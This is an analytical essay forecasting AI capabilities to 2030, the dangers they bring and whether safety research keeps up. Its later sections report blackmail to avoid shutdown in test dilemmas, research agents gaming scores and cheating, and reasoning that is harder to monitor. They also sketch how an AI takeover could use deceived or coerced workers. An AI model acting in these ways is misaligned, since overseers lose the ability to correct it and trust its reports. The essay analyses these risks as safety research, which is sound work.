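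AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters at predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

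A separate tournament avoids that problem by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

It is less clear that AI can get much better at forecasting. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and gives entrants the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 entrants had scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none had reliably beaten it. Beating the market price is possible, but the price already combines what many people know, so doing so probably requires new information or much better reasoning.

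### The combined forecast

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) distinguishes tasks that could be automated with a large but finite amount of computing from physical tasks that no amount of computing can automate. The table uses a looser version of this distinction. A limit is "hard" if money alone probably can't remove it before 2030, and "costly" if money probably can. The last two columns are judgements, and so is the choice of one main limit where several are close.

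| Capability | Binding limit now | Hard or costly | What would loosen it | Likely course to 2030 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Search on problems where failed attempts give few clues | Mostly costly | Stronger base models, cheaper reasoning | Fast progress, though famous open problems become scarce | High |
| Software and hacking | Reliability on long tasks, and requirements that tests miss | Costly | Better tests, checks at each stage | Fast progress until about 2028, then perhaps slower | High to 2028, medium after |
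| AI research | Compute for research, and people's choice of what to try | Costly | More efficient models, cheaper experiments, better research judgement | Faster than before 2025 on well-specified tasks; lasting acceleration uncertain | Low |
| Long open-ended work | Slow and expensive grading | Costly | AI graders that agree with experts | Commissioned projects improve quickly, original research later | Medium |
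| Persuasion | People's attention | Mostly hard | More people choosing to discuss politics with AI | Small gains per conversation; influence depends on use | Medium |
| Event forecasting | Information available before the event | Hard, but nobody knows where the ceiling is | Fresher or private data, better reasoning | Level with the best people or somewhat ahead | Medium |
| Robotics | Varied training data | Costly | Recordings of people, robots in use, better simulators | Reliable at many repeated tasks; few robots relative to workers | Medium |
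| Laboratory biology | Informative measurements and the time they take | Partly hard | Automated laboratories, earlier signs of outcomes | Much better advice and designs, but few extra approved drugs by 2030 | High for drugs, low for laboratory work |

### How one capability can end another's stall

Progress in one capability can remove the limit on another. Genewein and colleagues note that AI coding assistants can help build simulators, which would let developers produce more robot data by adding compute. Models that grade research as experts do could provide the feedback that open-ended work lacks. AI that designs better chips would help every capability, though manufacturing would delay the benefit.

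When data is the binding limit, any source that supplies enough of it can end the stall, although a better simulator would not relieve a shortage of reducers. Suppose human operators would record enough robot data by 2032, and a simulator has a 50% chance of making those recordings unnecessary by 2029. The stall then has a 50% chance of ending by 2029 instead of 2032.

Forecasters can look for spillovers by checking whether Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index falls from one model to the next on the same broad set of tasks.

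Spillovers may also fail to appear. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible "narrow" acceleration, in which AI becomes much better at improving algorithms but a lack of data holds back more broadly useful skills. Even the narrow acceleration could be brief. For example, software that uses chips at 50% of their potential can become only twice as efficient before further progress has to come from other sources.

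One rough estimate is that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised AI research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. A self-sustaining acceleration would need at least 15% per point. The researchers who made this estimate think the effect has been growing, so the threshold may not be far away. The doubling of progress that METR found at Anthropic doesn't show that AI has crossed the threshold, because the company was also adding chips and staff.

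### When the slowest step holds back the whole

Conversely, rapid progress in some tasks may achieve little because others remain slow. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such steps weak links and expects large economic gains only once AI can do the vast majority of them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking will be the last weak link and would prevent runaway growth even if AI did 99% of the work.

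How much the remaining human work matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, here between research tasks. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, if AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks and has unlimited compute, research output can rise by a factor of at most

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

as people move to the tasks AI can't do. The elasticity $\sigma$ is zero when research needs every task in fixed proportions. Tadepalli uses 0.61.

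| Share of tasks AI can do | Most output can grow, $\sigma=0$ | Most output can grow, $\sigma=0.61$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 6× |
| 90% | 10× | 370× |
| 99% | 100× | 134,000× |

The last 1% is a limit, but even in the stricter case it allows a hundredfold increase. Weak links are therefore a better reason to expect modest early gains than a low permanent ceiling. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a related reply by Davidson and colleagues, who find that growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

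The formula fails when extra people can't speed up the remaining work, as in long drug trials. The weak-link argument is therefore strongest for laboratory biology and weakest for mathematics and software.

### One forecast under two cases

We can estimate the probability that AI will succeed at 80% of one-year software tasks by the end of 2030, about 49 months away, under two scenarios for compute growth. Reaching that level from a 40-hour horizon at 50% success takes about eight doublings. In the first scenario, compute keeps growing at its present rate. In the second, its growth rate halves after 24 months, around the start of 2029, and the horizon's growth rate halves with it, following the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues.

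The forecaster also needs to allow for uncertainty about the current pace. This table uses three doubling times: the latest reported figure, the one that recent compute growth would explain, and the long-run trend. Its probabilities are illustrative.

| Doubling time before any slowdown | Probability | Arrival if compute growth continues | Arrival if it halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 30% | 29 months | 33 months |
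| 5.4 months | 40% | 43 months | 62 months |
| 7 months | 30% | 56 months | 87 months |

If compute growth continues, the two faster paces meet the deadline, so the probability is 70%. If it halves, only the fastest does, and the probability falls to 30%. With a 60% chance of the slowdown, the overall probability is

$$0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.3=0.46$$

AI-assisted research might make up for the lost compute. A 25% chance that it does so fully would raise the probability in the slowdown case to 40% and the overall probability to 52%.

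Milestones that depend on the same input are more likely to be missed together. Suppose a second milestone depends on the same input as the first, with the same 70% and 30% probabilities, and the two are otherwise independent. The chance that both miss the deadline is then 33%, compared with 29% if they were fully independent. If both also depend on the same underlying pace of progress, the chance could reach 54%.

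### Signs that a forecast is wrong

A single surprising model is weak evidence against any of these forecasts. The signs below mean more if they persist over several generations of models.

| Capability | The forecast is too pessimistic if | The forecast is too optimistic if |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AI also poses new questions that mathematicians take up | AI resolves a falling share of equally hard problems |
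| Software and hacking | Horizons keep doubling every few months after compute growth slows | Test scores rise but horizons on companies' own work stay flat |
| AI research | A developer keeps up its pace after its research compute stops growing | Progress returns to its old pace while research compute keeps growing |
| Long open-ended work | Experts who don't know the author accept AI's answers to new research questions | AI graders' scores rise but experts' ratings don't |
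| Persuasion | Field experiments find large effects without arranged conversations | AI loses its lead over human experts in direct conversation |
| Event forecasting | Several systems reliably beat market prices on new questions | New superforecaster predictions put people clearly ahead |
| Robotics | Robots reach 99% success at varied tasks in unfamiliar homes | New tasks and places still need as much extra data as in 2026 |
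| Laboratory biology | Laboratories confirm far more results per year, and trials get shorter | AI designs keep failing in living cells as often as before |

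## Which dangers come first?

By December 2026, people were using AI in computer attacks, and Anthropic judged that its best models could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. AI had also found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, though no practical attack was publicly known. Dangers that require AI to operate without people will probably come later. If progress in robotics or open-ended work stalled, it would mostly delay those dangers.

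### The last missing capability

To date a danger, a forecaster can list every capability it requires and estimate when each will be available. The danger arrives when the last of them does. AI doesn't have to supply them all, because a person may already have the skill or money may buy it. If AI can supply capability $i$ from date $A_i$, and people or money can supply it from date $H_i$, the danger arrives at

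$$T=\max_i\,\min(A_i,H_i)$$

All the dates in this example are invented.

| Capability | Digital attack | Laboratory attack | Laboratory attack with a trained helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical design | 2026 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Following a long plan | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Skilled laboratory work | Not needed | 2034 | 2026 |
| **Danger arrives** | **2027** | **2034** | **2028** |

Without help, the laboratory attack isn't possible until the robots it needs are available. The helper makes it possible six years earlier, and technical design is then the last required capability to arrive.

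A group with enough experts doesn't need AI, so for some dangers AI mainly changes how many groups can make an attempt. It can also make a plot easier to hide by reducing the number of people needed. If each member has an independent 10% chance of giving the plot away, a plot with five members stays secret 59% of the time, and one with two members stays secret 81% of the time.

The forecast date will be too late if the forecaster overlooks a substitute, and too early if the list leaves out a difficult step. An attack before that date suggests a missed substitute. Repeated failures at an unlisted step suggest that the list was too short.

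### Computer attacks

Cyberattacks come early because every step is digital and software can check whether most steps worked. Other developers caught up quickly after Claude Mythos Preview's jump in exploiting software flaws. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI at first limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

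In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell security products, so they stand to benefit from the warning. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the month before, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no human attacker involved.

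A stall in robotics would not affect cyberattacks. If AI stopped improving at open-ended work, people would still have to choose targets and decide what to do with stolen data, as criminals already do. Slower compute growth would delay stronger models, but attackers could keep using the existing ones.

### The cryptography episode

Cryptographic research suits AI for much the same reasons as mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other improved on earlier attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected a system in use. The HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round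 AES*.

The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a complete attack is very easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A modest speed-up like the one on AES is harder to check, even with a Lean proof.

Two more discoveries caused alarm around the start of December. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, distinguishes between them. Anthropic published the first, a set of theoretical weaknesses in two "post-quantum" algorithms designed to withstand future quantum computers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that independent cryptographers considered the attack on these algorithms impractical.

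The other discovery, which remains secret, concerns cryptography in use today. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) cited the discovery when urging the operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum cryptography faster. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the official US post-quantum standards.

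Johnson notes that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems or said whether the attacks weaken them or break them completely. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince advised people to assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of public-key encryption.

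To read encrypted data, an attacker needs a copy of it, a weakness in the encryption, a practical way to exploit that weakness and enough computing power. AI has found the weakness, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later. The public doesn't know how close anyone is to a practical attack.

Attackers can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later, so even an attack that is years away matters now. Suppose a message has to stay secret for $x$ years and its sender will switch to safe encryption in $y$ years. Messages sent before the switch are at risk if a practical attack arrives within $x+y$ years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027. If they send a message just before they finish and it must stay secret for ten years, an attack that first becomes practical in 2036 could still expose it.

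The companies have restricted access to their findings, but secrecy may not last long, because two laboratories have already made such discoveries independently. They haven't published exact dates, so outsiders can't tell how far apart the discoveries were. Slower compute growth might delay further discoveries, but a stall in robotics would not.

### Biological weapons

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons already use a version of the required-capabilities method. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can do the job of the rare experts whom Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but below CB-2.

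In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from its tests, in which people worked with the model on difficult scientific projects. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. But no project has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also made frequent errors of judgement, such as treating a small variation on existing work as a major novelty.

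Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but doubts that these tests would reveal a sudden improvement in advance. He also asks what score would have crossed the threshold, which is a fair question because outsiders can't judge how close a model is to an unstated limit.

Mythos 5.2's errors resemble those that AI makes in other open-ended research, so a stall in that kind of research would probably delay new weapons. A stall in robotics would mainly hold back beginners, who gained little from AI in the 2025 laboratory trial, but wouldn't stop people who already have the skills. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons.

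But skilled people and money don't guarantee success. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both when it released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but it had grown a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have died.

The CB-2 threshold could also miss a danger from groups that already have experts. Anthropic changed the definition in August, and Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it now considers only whether a model can replace scarce expertise. A government weapons programme may have all the experts it needs and use AI to speed up their work. The large time savings in Anthropic's tests suggest that this could happen before a model can replace anyone.

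### Runaway AI research

Fully automated AI research requires engineering, compute for experiments and good judgement about what to try. The engineering is closest to ready. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 could complete some software tasks that no public model METR had tested had completed. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) later found Mythos 5.2 substantially better at verifiable tasks but still thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

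People can supply the missing judgement, so AI can speed up research long before it can do research without them. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Within two months, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for not treating Mythos 5.2 as having crossed the company's threshold for accelerated research. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing the progress it expected rather than what current models had done.

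If AI stalled at open-ended work, people would keep choosing research directions, but the present acceleration might continue. Slower growth in compute would probably cause the longest delay, unless research labour can replace experiments. If robotics stalled, only the later stage, in which AI builds its own chip factories, would be delayed.

### A takeover within three years?

AI could escape human control if it pursued goals its operators didn't want and they couldn't stop it. Forecasters therefore have to consider what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after incidents during cybersecurity tests made it less certain.

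A main claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the skills to cause harm without anyone noticing. The report lists the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale as a limitation. Its safety case depends partly on a weakness in the models that further progress could remove, even if their goals stay the same.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in November of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). The concern is that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. Kapoor and colleagues also expect rapid progress and take automated AI research seriously, but they think people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has effects.

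The two positions differ most on whether a takeover would have to wait for institutions to change. Hospitals and courts may take years to reorganise around AI, but attackers don't need their victims' cooperation, and AI companies already use their own agents throughout their research. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore weakest for dangers that start inside an AI company.

However, an AI system that seized control would still need electricity, chips and repairs. Even if demand surged, factories would probably make only a few million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, so a takeover before late 2029 would have to rely mostly on human workers. The AI could deceive, pay or threaten them, or use authority that organisations had already given to software. How quickly organisations let AI agents act without approval is therefore important evidence for both sides. Christiano's warning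 would be less convincing if more capable models exploited their graders less often.

### Concentration of power and job loss

A government or company that wants to dominate others usually needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse, strike or leak documents. AI that replaces these people removes this check on power. Surveillance, propaganda and administration are largely digital, so if robotics stalled, the check would remain only where the work depends on soldiers, police and other manual workers. Drones already weaken that remaining check because they can do some military work without humanlike hands.

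Slower compute growth might make concentration worse. When chips are scarce, the richest developers can outbid everyone else, and the groups that already have the strongest models keep their lead longer.

Morris and colleagues suggest that uneven AI capabilities also affect employment. They expect highly uneven AI to complement workers, who can specialise in what it does badly. A more even system might have little effect on jobs until it becomes cheaper than people, but it might then replace them quickly.

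But uneven AI can also eliminate jobs. Suppose five people each spend 80% of their time on tasks that AI takes over. One person could then do the remaining work for all five, so the other four keep their jobs only if customers want five times as much output. Whether AI complements workers therefore depends on demand as well as on AI's weaknesses.

Job losses could continue even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues expect today's abilities to become cheap enough for "Cognitive Industrialization", the large-scale automation of mental work. The tasks that still need people would then become bottlenecks, giving companies more reason to automate them.

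### What each stall would delay

The table lists the dangers roughly in the order they are likely to become serious. Both the order and the effects are judgements.

| Danger | State in December 2026 | If robotics stalls | If open-ended work stalls | If compute growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer attacks | Already happening | No effect | People still choose targets | Stronger attacks come later |
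| Known biological weapons | AI can help people with basic training | Beginners still lack manual skill | Little effect | Little effect |
| Weakened cryptography | Weaknesses found, no public attack | No effect | Little effect | Further discoveries come later |
| Job loss | Little effect on total employment | Many manual jobs last longer | Jobs that depend on judgement last longer | Little effect where current models are good enough |
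| Runaway AI research | Faster, but still led by people | Software research continues | People still choose directions | Probably the longest delay |
| New biological weapons | Rare experts still needed | Little effect on trained groups | Substantial delay | Some delay |
| Loss of control | Limited incidents | AI still needs people for physical work | Long, complex plans fail more often | More capable models come later |
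| Extreme concentration of power | A few groups have the strongest models | Rulers still need soldiers and police | Rulers still need skilled advisers | Could get worse |

### Is uneven AI safer?

Morris and colleagues give two opposing arguments about uneven AI. A system with superhuman skill in a narrow field but little common sense might pursue its objective without foreseeing the consequences, which they call the "Golem Problem". But a specialist that can't carry out a complex plan alone still depends on people, who may notice and stop a dangerous action.

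Both arguments have some support from 2026. OpenAI's models were skilled enough to break into Hugging Face but failed to avoid doing so by accident. Poor judgement made Mythos 5.2 less useful for developing new biological weapons. A weakness makes AI safer when causing harm requires the missing ability, and more dangerous when only avoiding harm requires it.

Dependence on people also protects against some dangers better than others. It works if the people involved understand the plan and would refuse to help. It doesn't work against a malicious expert who uses AI for the parts they can't do, and it works poorly if employees approve hundreds of actions a day without reading them. The protection can also disappear quickly, because a nearly complete plan may need only one new ability.

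Morris and colleagues also argue that a rising floor of general ability makes dangerous peaks more likely, since complex attacks combine reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. This is plausible, but they present no data, and the required-capabilities method supports only part of it. An attack is limited by the weakest ability it requires, not by the system's other weaknesses. For example, AI found flaws in cryptography while robots still struggled to clean kitchens. A forecaster should therefore track the weakest of the abilities that a particular danger requires. Morris and colleagues accept that tracking only the general floor could miss a sudden peak.

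Their claim is hard to test because floors and peaks both tend to rise with each generation of models, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. A better test would compare models with similar average ability but different floors and check whether those with higher floors later develop more dangerous peaks.

### How falling prices change the danger

An expensive capability concentrates power among the few who can afford it. As its price falls, more people can misuse it. If costs fall fourfold a year, a harmful project that needs \$10 million of computing today will need about \$10,000 worth in five years.

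Even if most people are harmless, wider access can increase the number of attacks. In a hypothetical example, 20 organisations can afford the project and each has a 1% chance of misusing it in a given year, so there is one misuse every five years on average. If a million people can afford it and one in 100,000 misuses it each year, there are ten misuses a year.

In 2026, rules often restricted access more than prices did. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a price of \$10 per million input tokens and \$50 per million output tokens. Five months later, the improved models cost \$8 and \$40 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model at the same price, but anyone can use Fable, while organisations must apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions on biology and hacking.

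Governments also influence who gets access. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that US officials asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Defense One (2026) reports that Anthropic had expanded its restricted programme for Mythos to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Such restrictions limit misuse but give the approved organisations an advantage over others.

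Restrictions become less effective as more developers build similar models. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, and by August, Defense One (2026) described a growing number of models with similar capabilities from several developers. Competition can therefore spread an ability faster than falling prices alone would.

As the price of any given AI capability falls, the danger shifts from a few actors controlling it to many people misusing it. But the newest capabilities may remain concentrated, so a small country could face criminals with cheap copies of last year's capabilities while a rival government has exclusive access to this year's.

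## Will safety research and defences keep up?

By December 2026, AI was speeding up safety work that a test could score, such as training a known fault out of a model. It helped much less with faults nobody had a test for, and it hardly shortened the time people need to install a software fix, approve a vaccine or pass a law. Protection is therefore most likely to fall behind digital threats when the defence depends on people.

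### AI agents that do alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine AI agents one of its standard problems: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents tried to maximise the share of the performance gap recovered,

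$$\text{PGR}=\frac{P-P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong}}-P_{\text{weak}}}$$

where $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $P_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and $P$ is its accuracy after training without them. If the teacher gets 60% right, the strong model could reach 80%, and a method brings it to 75%, the method recovers 0.75 of the gap.

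Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about \$18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they adapted the method badly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tend to rely on quirks of particular data and models. The agents also exploited shortcuts in the scoring, none of which the researchers had predicted.

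*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) describes an experiment in which agents tried to fix ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method, train a small model for about 30 minutes and receive a score. The score was the geometric mean of the improvement on several tests, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero.

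The best methods reduced all ten faults on tests the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did well in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke another into misbehaving. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers closed 20%.

That comparison is unfair to the humans because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Surprisingly, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. An agent cost about \$4 an hour, compared with \$150 for a researcher.

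The fixes may have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for this skill fell under all ten of the best methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points.

In another test, closer to what developers will need, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best solution scored 65% in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so 65% may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere. Still, the solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

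### Why safety may improve more slowly than capability

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Agents need a score to optimise against, and some faults have no test because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to study. Even known faults need more than one test. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

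Rare faults are also expensive to measure. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing no fault in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the fault occurs less than once in 1,000 runs, a developer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. Those runs take 50 machine-hours if each lasts a minute, but almost 25 machine-years if the fault appears only during three-day projects. The developer can run the projects in parallel but still has to pay for all of them, and has to repeat the whole test after each attempted fix.

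This affects capability research less, because a single correct proof or working program is informative. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, though they don't expect it to stop improving.

Agents can also cheat. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agent had repeated a run to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported results came from cheating, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

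The Evaluation Problem is hardest when people can't judge an AI's behaviour at all. *Returning to ARC* argues that monitoring and better training will probably fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen. The essay also argues that different methods are likely to fail at around the same time, so combining them may add less protection than it seems to.

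### How much of safety is ordinary engineering?

One reply is that much safety work is ordinary engineering, in which people find a fault, trace its cause and fix it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers traced this largely to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. When they added descriptions of tools to the training chats, the models improved faster on such tests, although no chat required the tools.

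Research on what happens inside models has also become more practical. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team turned from reverse-engineering models to problems on which it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work likely to help within 18 months.

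But engineers can fix only the faults they notice. evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. The engineering view is convincing for faults that appear early and often, but much less so for a fault that first appears in a model able to hide it, because the first visible failure could be catastrophic.

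Capability gains can also weaken defences that already work. Developers often look for problems by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Safety teams therefore need new tools, such as direct inspection of a model's internal activity, partly to keep the protection they had.

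### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

No developer can train a model on every situation it will meet, so good behaviour has to carry over from the training examples to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training data on Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often the model chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas.

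| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI behaves well and explains its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data did as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas with 28 times less text, even though the AI in it only gave advice. The model trained on it also did best on a broader audit, whereas training on similar dilemmas lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for it, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

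Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier study by Kutasov and colleagues, because Lindsey describes what usually happens and they showed that broad generalisation is possible on older models. They found the same problem with the most obvious training data, and their advice data was the best of many datasets they tried, so its results are a poor guide to what a typical attempt achieves.

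The documents a model is trained on before alignment training also seem to affect the outcome. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values. Developers can use this to improve generalisation, but it also means a method that works for one model may not work for the next.

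Falling failure rates on tests that resemble the training data are weak evidence that alignment training is keeping up. If it is keeping up, failures should also become rarer in audits with newly invented scenarios and in real use.

### The race to install software fixes

AI can help defenders find software flaws faster than people can repair them. When developers release a fix, attackers can study it to learn about the flaw, and every website without the fix stays exposed.

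The damage such a flaw can do depends on how quickly people install the fix. Suppose ten million sites are vulnerable, and half of those still vulnerable install the fix every five days. If attackers need 20 days to build a working attack, about 600,000 sites are still exposed when it is ready. If AI cuts that to two days, about 7.6 million are. Finding the flaw sooner doesn't change these numbers, because sites start installing the fix and attackers start building the attack only when the flaw becomes public.

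AI can also write fixes, but someone has to check that they don't break anything. If the Linux kernel's maintainers could review 20 fixes a week, they would need almost a year to deal with the nearly 1,000 flaws that OpenAI's system found there. Automatic updates and better tests would shorten this, and developers can avoid the race by having AI check new software before they release it.

### Vaccines, laws and institutions

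Biological defences are slower still. In January 2020, Moderna and its partners settled the design of their Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public. The US regulator authorised it 11 months later. AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only a few days. Saving more time would require preparation, such as factories ready to switch products and trials that regulators have approved in outline. Good ventilation and stocks of masks help against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet.

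Laws can take years to pass. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024. In that time, METR's time horizon for software tasks would grow almost 50-fold if it doubled every seven months, and about 2,000-fold at the latest reported pace. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating the act, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models. Laws that set duties for any model above a given level of risk go out of date more slowly than laws about particular products, but regulators must then be able to measure the risk.

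### What a compute slowdown would do for safety

Slower growth in compute would most help defences that depend on how fast people can act. If a dangerous capability arrived in four years instead of two, legislators and website owners would have twice as long to prepare. Automated alignment research would gain less, because the agents that do it would also improve more slowly. A chip shortage would hardly affect experiments that need one chip for half an hour, but it could make long tests of AI agents harder to afford.

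Weaker developers would catch up only if a slowdown affected the leader more than it affected them. Suppose a follower has a quarter of the leader's compute and both grow fourfold a year. The follower is then one year behind. If only the leader's growth falls to twofold, the follower catches up in two years. If both slow to twofold, the follower still has a quarter of the leader's compute but is now two years behind. A general shortage could therefore give the leader more time to test its models without losing its position, while a limit on only the leading company or country would put pressure on it to test less thoroughly.

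A shortage of chips would also give developers more reason to look for better algorithms. Outsiders can spot data centres in satellite images, but they can't see a new algorithm that improves a model on chips already in use. Progress might therefore be slower on average but harder to predict. Morris and colleagues suggest that large changes in the jaggedness index may give early warning of safety problems, although a change shows up only after someone has trained and tested the model.

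Gains can also build up during a slowdown. If developers trained no larger models for two years while chips and algorithms improved at the rates given by Genewein and colleagues, the same spending would then buy about 20 times as much effective compute. The first new model could be a much bigger jump than safety teams are used to.

### A slowdown by choice

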